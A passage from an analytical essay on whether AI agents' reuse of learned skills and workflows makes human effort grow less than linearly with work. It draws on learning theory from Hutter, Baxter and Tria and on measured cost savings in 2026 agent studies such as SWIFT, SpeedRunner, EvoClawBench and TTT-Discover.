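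Other features of real work would slow the decline or stop it. The toy learner assumes that the same question always has the same answer, but two clients may want failed cards retried on different schedules. Hutter shows that if answers vary at random, the error falls towards a positive floor instead of zero. Decisions may also depend on one another in layers. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's result with a model in which a hierarchy of hidden rules generates the data. In that model the learning curve is S-shaped, so the error barely moves at first, then drops quickly around a threshold. An agent that had to work out a firm's design conventions from finished systems might likewise save its users little effort for a long time and then a great deal.

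A learner that generalises could do better than Hutter's, because it can sometimes answer a new question from its similarity to old ones. Current agents clearly do this. We can't tell from the toy model how much generalising changes the exponent, as opposed to giving the agent a head start.

### Costs that return with every task

There is also a long line of theory in which the cost per task does reach a floor. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper first published in 2000, studied a learner that faces many related tasks, such as recognising one person's face after another. The learner acquires a set of features that help with all faces, and then, for each person, a small set of weights that combines the features. If there are k features and the part of the network that computes them has W adjustable parameters, then learning n tasks together takes roughly

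k + W/n

examples per task, at a fixed level of accuracy. The general form is a + b/n, where b is the cost of what the tasks share and a is the cost of what is peculiar to each. Over n tasks the total is an + b, so the learner pays b once and a every time.

With a = 50 and b = 350, the formula gives results similar to the billing firm's experience. The first system takes 400 units of effort. The average per system falls to 57 over fifty systems and to barely above 50 over 10,000. Total effort is then nearly proportional to the number of systems, as we would expect from Liang's argument.

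How many examples the firm can save per task depends on *a*. Baxter points out that learning many tasks together brings no improvement if they share no features, while with no task-specific weights the number of examples needed per task falls towards zero as 1/n. An upper bound like this cannot alone show that related tasks need fewer examples when learned together, as *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) notes, because learning them separately might take fewer examples than its own upper bound allows. Baxter therefore also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form for networks with yes-or-no outputs. With fewer examples than that, any learning method will fail on some set of n tasks. This is a worst-case result, and the tasks a firm actually meets may be easier.

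*A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* also shows that a learner gains nothing from seeing many tasks if it already knows how tasks in its environment vary. An AI agent has already learned much about software in training, so it may have done much of the shared learning before it builds its first billing system. The work per system would then fall less between the firm's first system and its fiftieth than it would with a less knowledgeable agent, although both systems would take less work.

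Hutter and Baxter reach different results because they treat peculiarities differently. In Baxter's model, each task has k weights of its own, which other tasks don't help the learner find. In Hutter's, any case can recur, however rare. Which model fits the billing firm depends on whether its clients' peculiarities repeat. If the fiftieth client's odd discount resembles one the twelfth client asked for, it is a rare case the firm has already met. If it resembles nothing before it, and the next client will bring something equally new, it belongs to a. Most work probably contains some of each, in which case ν would fall as a power law towards a floor.

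In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) hypothesize a rule of exactly this form for robots that turn a few demonstrations into reusable skills. The teaching needed for a new task would be D∞ + B·X^(−β), where D∞ is the floor and X is the reusable experience that the robot has verified and can still find and apply. Two robots with equally long histories may therefore have very different values of X. This could matter for the exponent, because if a growing library becomes harder to search, X grows more slowly than the number of tasks, and teaching falls more slowly too. Nie and colleagues suggest testing the rule by recording how many minutes of a teacher's time each new task takes as experience builds up.

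Baxter's learner sees its n tasks together, whereas a firm's clients arrive one at a time. Wang, Zhang and Vinayak (2025), in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure*, show that the result still holds when tasks arrive one at a time. For each new task, their algorithm takes a few examples and tests whether its current shared features are good enough. If they are, it learns only the task-specific part. If not, it collects more examples and relearns the features from this task and the earlier ones that failed the test. The number of failures has a limit that does not depend on how many tasks arrive, even if an adversary chooses their order. In simulations with 50 tasks, the algorithm learned or updated its features three times when the tasks shared three underlying features, and about five times when they shared five.

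The total effort is therefore a one-off amount for the features plus an amount for each task. Part of the effort on each task goes to the test, which the learner has to run even after the features have stopped changing, because only the test can show that they still fit. This is similar to the checking in the worked example, where someone has to confirm that the next task is as familiar as it looks, even when everything the tasks share is known.

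### How varied the earlier tasks must be

These savings require that the tasks share something, that the learner can represent it, and that the earlier tasks reveal enough of it. Baxter's upper bound on the number of earlier tasks is proportional to W, so it would be enormous for a large network. In practice, far fewer tasks may be enough. Baxter cites an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, although the network that computed the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

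Later work replaced the number of tasks with a measure of their variety. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define task diversity as the extent to which the earlier tasks cover the range of the shared features. When the tasks are diverse, every example from every earlier task helps the learner find these features, and the learner then needs examples from a new task only to learn what is specific to it. With half the diversity, the learner needs about four times as many examples from each earlier task to keep the same error. Fifty billing systems for domestic clients may teach an agent a great deal about failed cards but nothing about foreign taxes, so the novel share ν would jump if the fifty-first client sold abroad.

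It is hard to know in advance whether past tasks have been diverse enough. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025), which studies models that generate data such as images, says the assumption of diversity is hard to verify in practice. Without that assumption, the main error term in the paper's guarantee shrinks only with more earlier tasks, not with more data from each one. *Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) drops the assumption for a sequence of simple decision problems. Its method still beats learning each problem alone if the problems are long and numerous enough, but its guarantee is weaker than those that assume diversity and includes a fixed overhead for every task.

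In all of these results, experience with earlier tasks reduces the effort a new one takes without changing how that effort grows. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves that experience can also change the growth for a learner whose error on a new task falls as a power of the number of examples from that task. More data from earlier tasks can increase the exponent, up to the best that any available set of features allows. If the exponent rises from 0.4 to 0.5, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 10 per cent takes 100 examples instead of about 320, and an error of 1 per cent takes 10,000 instead of 100,000. The reduction is therefore greater when more accuracy is required.

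So learning across tasks can change a scaling exponent, at least in theory. But the theorem relates the number of examples to accuracy, not human effort to task size. The exponent also improves very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the amount of earlier data. The proof requires technical conditions on the set of possible features, and Fukuchi and colleagues say that finding concrete sets that meet these conditions is an important open problem.

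### Where one task ends

Every example so far has assumed that it is obvious where one task ends and the next begins, but the calculated effort depends heavily on where we draw the boundaries. In the worked example, ν starts at 0.5 and falls as i^(−0.5) from one task to the next. At that rate, 100,000 decisions require 50,000 units of specification if we count them as a single task, 9,300 if we count them as a hundred tasks of 1,000 decisions, and about 3,100 if we count them as a thousand tasks of 100 decisions. The work is the same in each case, and a firm cannot save effort by relabeling the parts of a project as separate tasks.

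The formula assumes that the agent learns only at the boundaries between tasks, so each boundary must mark a real event, such as the firm writing down its answers after a delivery. If the firm writes them down once a week, a week's work counts as one task in the formula, however the contracts divide it.

Hutter's learner has no such boundaries because it stores each case as soon as it occurs. The number of new cases depends only on how many decisions it has made. Suppose the first 1,000 decisions include 500 novel ones, and the number of novel decisions then grows with the square root of the total. After 100,000 decisions there have been 5,000 novel ones, whether the work consisted of a hundred small systems or one large one. Doubling the size of a single system then multiplies the specification it needs by about 1.4. The second half of a large system therefore needs less specification than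 the first half, for the same reason that the fiftieth small system needs less than the first.

The claim that amortisation only moves the novelty boundary runs into difficulty when a long job is made of similar parts. Liang would count a power-law decline in ν within one task as falsifying the framework, but not the same decline across tasks. A billing system for twenty countries could be counted as one task or twenty, so the same decline could fall into either category. Liang can separate the two only by relying on the model's assumption that the agent's knowledge stays fixed until a task is over.

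Baxter noticed a similar ambiguity in face recognition. Recognising a group of n people can be treated as one problem with n possible answers, or as n separate problems that each concern one person. If every image serves all n problems, both descriptions require about nk + W examples in total. Baxter prefers the second description because the theory then also guarantees that the features will work for a face outside the group.

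The equivalence holds only if the parts of the job resemble one another, as the rules for twenty countries might, and the agent can use in one part what it learned in another. In a research project or an unusual piece of software, the second half may raise questions that have little to do with the first half, and a very large project may raise a wider range of questions than a hundred small ones. When both conditions hold, specification for a single large task can grow with an exponent below 1, although checking may still keep total effort linear.

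### Moving on to newer work

A defender of the linear law can reply that people do not keep ordering the same thing. Once billing systems are easy to build, the firm takes on work it used to turn down, and ν rises again. Liang expects something similar across the economy and, following the economist Daron Acemoglu, argues that AI creates new tasks, such as directing agents and designing ways to check their output.

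In the worked example, suppose the firm switches to a new kind of system after every hundred tasks, and nothing carries over from one kind to the next. Each kind needs 9,300 units of specification, so 10,000 tasks need about 930,000. This total grows in proportion to the number of tasks. It is more than nine times the 99,000 units needed by a firm that never switches, but less than a fifth of the 5,000,000 the firm would need if it learned nothing. Switching this often keeps the average ν from falling below 0.093. That floor is lower if the firm switches less often or if the new kinds have something in common with the old ones.

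Tria and colleagues have a model in which new things lead to more new things. An urn contains balls of different colours. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with r more balls of the same colour, which makes familiar colours more likely to come up again. If the colour has never come up before, they also add s + 1 balls in colours that are new to the urn. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger:

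- If s is smaller than r, the number of colours drawn grows as n^(s/r), and the share of draws that are new keeps falling. With r = 8 and s = 5, the exponent is 0.625.
- If s is larger than r, the share of new draws settles at (s − r)/(s + 1). With r = 5 and s = 8, a third of all draws bring something new, however long the process goes on.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) explains that in an older version of the urn, where one novelty doesn't help bring about another, the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of n. So the reply about newer work amounts to the claim that each finished task opens up more new possibilities than the firm's habits can outweigh.

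The records that Tria and colleagues studied give the reply some support. New songs by the same artist cluster in time far more than they would by chance, which suggests that one discovery prompts the next. But in every activity they measured, the number of new things grew more slowly than the activity itself. Listeners and Wikipedia contributors could have spent all their time on what was new to them, yet they returned to familiar things more and more. A firm may behave differently, because competitors can drive down the price of familiar work and push the firm towards unfamiliar work.

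Even if the reply is right about how people behave, it has no bearing on whether effort grows in proportion to the amount of work of a given kind. A firm that moves on after a hundred billing systems could still have built the next one with 50 units of specification. Its people are as busy as before because they chose harder work. The reply does give a good reason to doubt that human effort will become a negligible part of everything agents do.

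The billing firm could separate the two effects by recording, for each system, how many questions no earlier answer covered, how many decisions the system contained, and the kind of client. The trend in the novel share among clients of one kind would give α, and a levelling-off would indicate a floor. Comparing this with the trend across all clients would show how far the move to newer work had offset the gain from learning.

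## Agents that reuse workflows and skills: measured savings

A language model does not remember earlier jobs, so an agent has to work out the same things again on a second billing system unless something outside the model stored them the first time. Researchers have built several kinds of external store, and in 2026 some began to measure the resources these stores use as well as how much they help.

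### How agents store and retrieve what they learned

The simplest way to store a skill is as a written procedure. The billing firm might keep a page on failed cards, with rules for how often to retry and when to email the customer. The agent has to read the page and reason through it every time. A program avoids most of that work. If the firm has a function that calculates the tax on an invoice, the agent supplies the country and the amount and gets the answer back without reasoning about tax. A workflow template fixes the order of the steps and the tools for each one, but leaves the content open. For example, the steps might be to write the code, run the tests and try again after a failure.

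Developers usually call a stored procedure or program a skill. An agent with many skills normally sees a short description of each and opens a skill's full document only after choosing that skill, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026).

How an agent's procedures are stored can matter as much as their content. In *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents solve training problems, collected the successful attempts, and had a model write instructions for the steps that recurred most often, such as checking an alibi in a murder mystery. They then gave the agents these procedures in three forms. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of reasoning problems.

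| Form of the stored procedures | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 68.2% |
| Documents that the agent reads | 51.8% | 66.1% |
| Python programs | 48.3% | 69.8% |
| Instructions that a separate call to the model carries out | 67.4% | 77.7% |

With Gemini, agents that read the documents did slightly worse than agents with no stored procedures, but the same text raised accuracy by almost ten points when a separate call carried it out. The method also needs some successes to learn from. On a trip-planning test where the agent had solved only two training problems, accuracy stayed near zero.

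Programs may also change how the agent's own effort grows with the size of a task. Once a function can apply a tax rule to every country on a list, the agent calls it once, however long the list is. An agent with only a written procedure has to apply it to each country itself. The function saves effort only on routine decisions, because someone still has to decide how to handle any country whose rules it does not cover.

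### The break-even point

Building a skill is worthwhile only if the agent reuses it often enough. The break-even point is

N* = build cost / (direct cost − reuse cost)

where the direct cost is the cost of doing a task without the skill, and the reuse cost is the cost of doing it with the skill. If a skill costs $30 to build and cuts the cost of a task from $2.00 to $1.50, it pays for itself after 60 tasks. If it cuts the cost only to $1.90, that takes 300 tasks. When reuse costs as much as direct work, no number of reuses will recover the build cost, and when it costs more, every reuse adds to the loss.

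Reuse can raise the cost of a task because the agent has to find the stored material, read it, and deal with any mistakes it causes. Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with CodeGraph, an index that lets a coding agent look up functions by name instead of searching through files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the index cut repeated reading of the same code by more than 75 per cent, but the cost of a task rose by 12 per cent on one of two test sets. On the other, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance. Each lookup returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary search, and the main model took over reading that a cheaper model had done before.

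If a skill also changes how often the agent succeeds, the formula should use the cost per success. An agent that spends $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 80 per cent of the time spends $1.25 per success. If a skill lowers these figures to $0.90 and 60 per cent, each success costs $1.50.

Passing the break-even point does not lower the scaling exponent. As in Baxter's result, the total effort is a one-off amount plus an amount for each task. In the long run it therefore grows in proportion to the number of tasks, N, unless reuse takes less and less effort, for example because the agent keeps improving its library.

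### Transferring workflow designs

*Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether workflow designs for some kinds of problem can help with others. A workflow here is a program that passes a problem through several model calls and tools. An existing system, AFlow, searches for a workflow from scratch for every kind of problem. It proposes one, runs it on sample problems, revises it and tries again.

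Du and colleagues' system, SWIFT, compares high-scoring and low-scoring workflows recorded in earlier searches and turns the differences into design rules. It also collects formatting requirements from workflows whose reasoning was correct but whose answers were in a format the next program could not read. For a new kind of problem, a model receives these rules, a brief description of the problem, and some good workflows for other kinds of problems. It then writes a complete workflow in a single pass.

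The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and withheld all records of the kind of problem they were testing. SWIFT averaged 85.3 per cent on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 82.3 per cent for AFlow. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, AFlow's search cost $22.50 and took three hours, while SWIFT's design cost $0.004 and took eight seconds.

SWIFT depends on earlier searches, though, and somebody had to pay for them. Du and colleagues argue that those searches had already served their own purpose, but they also calculate what happens if SWIFT bears their full cost:

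N* = 112.50 / (22.50 − 0.004) ≈ 5

After five tasks, SWIFT is cheaper than fresh search, and each further workflow costs about $0.004. This break-even point follows from the assumptions, because $112.50 is the price of five searches at $22.50 each. Any method that needed records from five searches and then designed workflows almost for free would break even at the same point, whatever a search cost. The more informative result is that so few searches were enough. On four other benchmarks, which had supplied no records, SWIFT's workflows beat the model on its own by between 3 and 27 percentage points.

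The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the workflows. On the 486 MATH problems, SWIFT's workflow cost $1.73 to run, slightly more than AFlow's at $1.66. Reuse removed nearly all of the design cost but did not reduce the running cost, which grows with the number of problems. The search used by another system, MaAS, cost $3.38, but the resulting design cost only $0.42 to run on the same problems. Its accuracy was 51.8 per cent, compared with 55.1 for SWIFT. At those rates, MaAS becomes cheaper overall for a firm that runs the same workflow on more than about 1,250 problems.

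Transferred designs did worst on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In one puzzle, each fruit's price was three times the number of letters in its name. The workflow, modelled on arithmetic problems, searched for a pattern in the prices and missed the connection to the letters. When Du and colleagues supplied examples only from the wrong field, accuracy fell from 55.1 to 47.7 per cent on MATH and from 83.3 to 70.4 per cent on MBPP, a programming benchmark. These results fit the theory of transfer, which requires task diversity.

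### Skills that coding agents write for themselves

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues directly measured the cost of writing skills. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and a simpler open-source agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. Each of the four agent-model combinations first attempted 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They found three common kinds of waste in the records: agents reread code they had already seen, rewrote scripts nearly identical to earlier ones, and reran tests without having changed anything. Together these accounted for 7 to 23 per cent of the cost of a task.

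The researchers had the model in each combination study the records and write rules against such waste. Each set contained 23 to 41 rules. They then tested the rules on 200 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. They favoured costlier tasks when selecting from SWE-bench Pro.

The largest saving was 22.3 per cent, for Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 on the Verified tasks. The cost per task fell from about $0.64 to $0.50, and the success rate barely changed. But writing the rules cost $37.59. Spread over the 300 test tasks, that cost adds 12.5 cents to each and reduces the saving to 2.7 per cent. At about 14 cents saved per task, it takes roughly 264 tasks to recover the cost of writing the rules.

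The 300 test tasks were not all of that kind, and on the Pro tasks the same rules saved only 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Over both test sets, the rules saved about $35, slightly less than the $37.59 they cost to write. After including the writing cost, only one of the eight pairings of agent and test set still had a clear saving, at just under 10 per cent. With Qwen, whose tasks cost only about 13 cents each, the total cost rose by 8 to 12 per cent. Hu and colleagues point out that the writing cost would add less than 2 per cent if the agents used the rules on 3,000 tasks.

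The researchers also wrote seven general principles themselves, such as revising an existing script instead of writing a similar one. These cut costs by up to 41.7 per cent and produced clear savings in six of the eight pairings. Hu and colleagues suggest that general principles carry over better than the agents' own rules, many of which addressed specific incidents, such as trouble with quotation marks in a command.

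This comparison leaves out the researchers' time, which matters when measuring human effort. Suppose the principles took ten hours to work out, at $100 an hour. The largest saving in money was about 36 cents a task, for Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 on the Pro tasks. Even at that rate, the principles would pay for themselves only after about 2,800 tasks. A large firm could reach that number quickly, particularly since the same seven principles served all four combinations.

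### Skills that never break even

Reuse should be easiest when the agent faces the same task again. Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *EvoClawBench* with 100 tasks in office work, coding, data analysis and similar fields. An agent did each task directly, then with a skill it had written in advance, and then with a skill it had written after a first attempt. They tested five models in each of two agent programs, OpenClaw and nanobot.

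Skills had no consistent effect on success. In nanobot, writing a skill after a first attempt raised MiniMax-M2.7's average score from 91.0 to 94.5 per cent, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 77.8 to 1.0 per cent. DeepSeek had produced no skills in that condition, so bad advice in a skill cannot explain the drop, which probably came from a failure in some part of the procedure.

Peng and colleagues calculated break-even points for 12 of the tasks, using OpenClaw and GPT-5.4 mini. Neither kind of skill ever broke even in tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) or in dollars, because working with the skill used at least as many tokens and cost at least as much as working directly. In elapsed time, skills written in advance broke even after 14 reuses, and skills written after a first attempt broke even after nine. Scores were slightly lower with skills than without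 them.

These results are fragile because they come from only 12 tasks, with a single run in each condition. In a further check on four tasks, a real skill raised the average score by 4 points, while an empty one raised it by 20. Since an empty skill contains no guidance, chance or some other feature of the set-up can evidently affect scores more than a skill's content does. The 12-task result shows that reuse can fail to bring a net benefit even on an identical task, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

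### SpeedRunner and a change of task

In all the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the skills before measuring how well they worked. SpeedRunner, the system in *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent keep revising its skill library as it works. In one experiment, the researchers changed the kind of task halfway through.

SpeedRunner stores skills as programs in a library. The agent attempts ten tasks with its current library, and the system saves a full record of each attempt. A second agent then updates the library. It writes code to search the records, for instance to count how often a function failed, and it can add, rewrite or delete functions. It also hides minor helper functions from the first agent, leaving it fewer to choose from. The cycle then repeats with ten new tasks. The agent never retries an old task, because that would often be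 impossible in real work.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini for both roles and ran 200 tasks in each of three simulated environments. ScienceWorld is a text version of school science experiments, BabyAI gives the agent instructions to carry out on a grid, and Crafter is a survival game. After every 50 tasks, they tested the agent on 30 tasks it never trained on, and repeated each experiment three times. They compared SpeedRunner with three main alternatives: an agent without a library, an agent that kept written advice, and Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which adds new functions but never revises or removes old ones.

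SpeedRunner was the only method whose cost fell as experience accumulated; ASI's costs rose as its library grew. SpeedRunner's reduction was largest in BabyAI, where the model generated about an eighth as much text per task as it did without a library, and success rose from about 67 per cent to nearly 100. The final library held only about six functions, and one or two calls often completed a task. The dollar figures include the cost of the programmer's work, spread over the ten tasks in each batch.

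Crafter was harder, and every method ended with less than 30 per cent of the possible achievements. SpeedRunner still did best, and it generated less than a third as much text as ASI or the agent with written advice. Huang and colleagues also tested whether stored programs, which repeat the same steps, fail when the surroundings are unpredictable. They removed the game's zombies in one version and doubled their number in another. SpeedRunner beat the agent without a library in every version, but written advice stopped helping once the game became random enough.

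#### From electrical circuits to classification

The agents spent 200 runs on ScienceWorld's electricity tasks and then moved to classification tasks with their libraries intact. All methods fell back towards the success rate and cost of an agent without a library. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little the two kinds of task have in common, since knowing how to wire a circuit does not help much in sorting living things from non-living ones. The methods then improved again on the new tasks, and SpeedRunner had the highest success rate and the lowest cost.

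This fits the account in which the novel fraction falls within one kind of work and jumps when the work changes. A firm that kept switching would have to spend new effort on each kind of task, as Liang's argument implies. But we can't tell from a single switch whether learning a new kind takes less effort with practice. Testing that would require giving the agents a third, fourth and fifth kind of task and comparing how quickly they improved on each.

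The library sizes hint that some of the effort spent learning one kind of task carries over to the other. After training on both kinds, SpeedRunner had about 40 functions. When Huang and colleagues trained it separately on each kind, it ended with about 31 functions for electricity and 30 for classification, so the combined library was a third smaller than the two separate ones together. ASI's combined library had about 160 functions, more than the total of 130 in its separate libraries, which averaged 73 and 57. SpeedRunner may have found functions that served both kinds of task, or it may have deleted some that only the first kind needed.

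To see what the agents had kept, the researchers tested them again on the electricity tasks.

| Method | What it stores | Change in success on electricity tasks | Change in their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner | Functions it can revise or delete | −3.3 points | −27.1% |
| ASI | Functions it can only add to | +4.4 points | +40.6% |
| Written advice | Notes in the agent's instructions | −5.6 points | +6.8% |

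With 30 test tasks and three repetitions, the changes in success amount to three, four and five attempts out of 90, which could easily be due to chance. The differences in cost are much larger. ASI kept everything it had learned about circuits, but its agent had to work with a library full of functions for other tasks. SpeedRunner's cost on electricity tasks fell while it was practising something else, probably because its programmer kept tidying the shared code. If these trends continued over many kinds of task, ASI's reuse cost would keep rising and might eventually exceed the direct cost.

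#### Limits of the comparison

ASI normally tests each new function by repeating the task it came from. Huang and colleagues removed this step because their agents could not retry tasks. When they restored it for the electricity tasks, ASI succeeded more often but used no fewer tokens. SpeedRunner still had a higher average success rate and generated about 65 per cent less text.

The results also depend on the model. SpeedRunner again used the least text with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen-3.5-27B, but it succeeded significantly less often than written advice in all three environments with Gemini, and in ScienceWorld with Qwen. In Crafter, calls to Gemini fell by 94 per cent over training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the programs had taken over decisions that needed fresh judgement. A library can apparently lead an agent to treat a new situation as one it already knows how to handle.

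### Separating a skill's effect from other causes

SpeedRunner's results may not be enough to show that small libraries are better than large ones. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers evaluate skills and explains why conclusions of this sort often go further than the experiments allow. Running the same tasks with and without a skill system shows the system's total effect, and replacing one system with another shows the effect of the replacement, but neither comparison identifies which part of the system was responsible.

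SpeedRunner and ASI differ in much more than the size of their libraries. SpeedRunner can delete functions, hides some of them from the agent, and analyses its records with code. When Huang and colleagues removed features one at a time in BabyAI, removing code-based record analysis raised token use the most. The comparison of 40 functions with 160 therefore does not show how much the number of functions contributed.

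Skills can also raise an agent's success rate simply by making it do more work. A fair test of efficiency therefore gives agents with and without skills the same budget. Zhang cites a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from added skills and memory often disappeared when the plain agent was allowed 15 steps instead of 10. Extra computation might also explain part of the improvement Lei and colleagues found with DeepSeek, where their method had the highest average cost of those compared. It cannot explain SpeedRunner's gains in BabyAI, where the agent succeeded more often at lower cost.

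Counting the tasks on which a skill helped or hurt can be misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on every task, with or without the skill. If it tries each task once each way, it will succeed only without the skill on about a quarter of them. Zhang calculates that even with three attempts each way, the skill would appear to hurt about 34 per cent of tasks. Single-run results such as those in *EvoClawBench* therefore can't show which tasks a skill suits, although averages over many tasks are more reliable.

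### Human time and the shape of the curve

All the savings above are measured in tokens, money, success rates or running time. The benchmarks come with complete instructions and automatic grading, so nobody has to answer the agent's questions or check its work. In a firm, savings in computation could differ from savings in people's time. An agent might generate an eighth as much text while people made just as many decisions as before. Or a stored answer to a tax question might spare a client a long phone call but save hardly any tokens.

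The sums are also small compared with the cost of people's time. At $100 an hour, the 14 cents that the best agent-written rules saved per task would pay for about five seconds of a developer's time. A skill that needed thousands of tasks to recover its token cost could pay for itself almost immediately if it saved a few minutes of human checking per task. But a skill that occasionally misled the agent could just as easily cost more in human corrections than it saved in computing.

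Nie and colleagues come closest to addressing human effort, because they propose that the time a teacher must spend on each new robot task follows a power law with a floor. But they did not measure that time or fit a curve. Their relevant experiment compared two skill libraries on two related tasks. With six stored skills the robot succeeded in none of six trials, and with eight it succeeded in four. The median number of attempts needed to learn a task fell from 2.5 to 1.5, counting each failure as three attempts, the limit. This is some evidence that a larger library helps, but the proposed law remains a hypothesis because two library sizes cannot determine its floor, multiplier and exponent.

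SpeedRunner's experiments provide more points on the curve, but they are also too short to show whether effort per task keeps falling or levels off. Each run has five measurements. The first was taken before any learning, and the other four cover only a fourfold increase in experience, from 50 tasks to 200. The table below illustrates the problem with invented figures. In both columns, effort per task halves between 50 and 200 tasks, but one follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, while the other eventually levels off at a third of its value at 50 tasks.

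| Tasks completed | Cost without a floor | Cost with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The two curves differ by at most about 6 per cent over the first 200 tasks, too little to detect with 30 test tasks and three repetitions. By 2,000 tasks, one curve is more than twice as high as the other. An experiment ten times as long could therefore distinguish them, provided the kind of task stayed the same throughout.

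## Learning during one long task

An agent may also learn while it is still working on a task, so that an answer it gets in the first hour saves people a question in the tenth. Liang's model excludes this by assumption. Suppose that the agent always needs a person's answer at the first decision, needs one half the time at the second, and needs one with probability 1/t at the t-th. The expected specification effort over E decisions is then

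H_spec = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E

≈ ln E + 0.58

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares this with a constant novel fraction and with a slower decline.

| Novel fraction at decision t | Answers needed at E = 100 | Answers needed at E = 10,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100-fold |
| 1/√t | 19 | 199 | 11-fold |
| 1/t | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1.9-fold |

The logarithmic case is extreme because it requires the chance of meeting a new case to fall as fast as 1/t. In Hutter's model of a learner that stores every case it meets, that chance falls more slowly, with an exponent below 1. Checking each decision would also hide much of the benefit. At 0.05 units per decision, checking adds 5 units to the small task and 500 to the large one, so total effort still grows 50-fold.

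Two months before Liang's paper, researchers published a system that changes its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in the middle of a task. Yet Liang writes that "No current system demonstrates" learning within a task. Liang's reason is that agents add text to their context window, which the model reads as it works, but do not change their weights. This is a fair description of ordinary commercial chatbots. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database.

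### Scores, errors and human input

Whether that system is a counterexample depends on what improves as it works. The best score so far never falls, and it can rise even if the agent learns nothing. If every attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and over 99.9 per cent after 1,000, even though later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first.

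A falling error rate is better evidence of learning, because it means later attempts are better than earlier ones. But Liang's ν concerns only human input, and a falling error rate may not save people any work. If nobody was answering the agent's questions, there is no human input to reduce.

### Training a model on a single problem

The system is TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. "Test time" is the period when people use a model, after its ordinary training has ended. TTT-Discover keeps training a model during this period, on the one problem it is trying to solve:

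1. The system picks eight solutions from a store of earlier attempts. It favours those with high scores, but also gives a chance to those it has rarely built on.
2. Starting from each of the eight, the model writes 64 new attempts, which makes 512 in total.
3. A program runs every attempt and scores it, with zero for anything invalid.
4. The system adds the attempts to the store and adjusts the model's weights to make the best ones more likely.

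After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, TTT-Discover returns the best solution. One excellent attempt is therefore worth more than many good ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score. To reflect this, TTT-Discover weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score. At β = 10, an attempt that scores 1.0 counts about 150 times as much as one that scores 0.5. The system adjusts β during training because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one gives the model too little to learn from later.

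The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A run cost about $500, or two cents per attempt. The table gives some of the results, and its last column shows the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training or reuse of earlier solutions.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover | Best of 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.380906 |
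| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 | 1.51004 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 | 0.9344 |
| Program for an H100 graphics chip, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 | 5,390 |
| Programming contest on a fishing-net puzzle (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 | 554,171 |

The Erdős problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. The autocorrelation inequalities concern how a function overlaps with shifted mirror images of itself. TTT-Discover also set records in a second programming contest and in removing noise from gene activity data. It only matched the best known results for packing circles into a square, and it did not beat the top human entry in a second competition for chip programs.

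On the Erdős problem, even the untrained model beat the earlier record when it had 25,600 tries. More attempts can therefore explain part of the success, but not the result on the H100 chip. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the effects of training and reuse there, with the same number of attempts in every case. These are the running times, in microseconds, of the fastest program from each version:

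| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training alone achieved almost nothing and reuse alone achieved a lot, but only the combination beat the best human program. The training objective also mattered, since training for a higher average score brought the time down only to 1,986. With training, the typical attempt kept improving throughout the run, whereas scores stagnated when the weights stayed fixed. TTT-Discover therefore learns during a task, in the sense that its later attempts are better.

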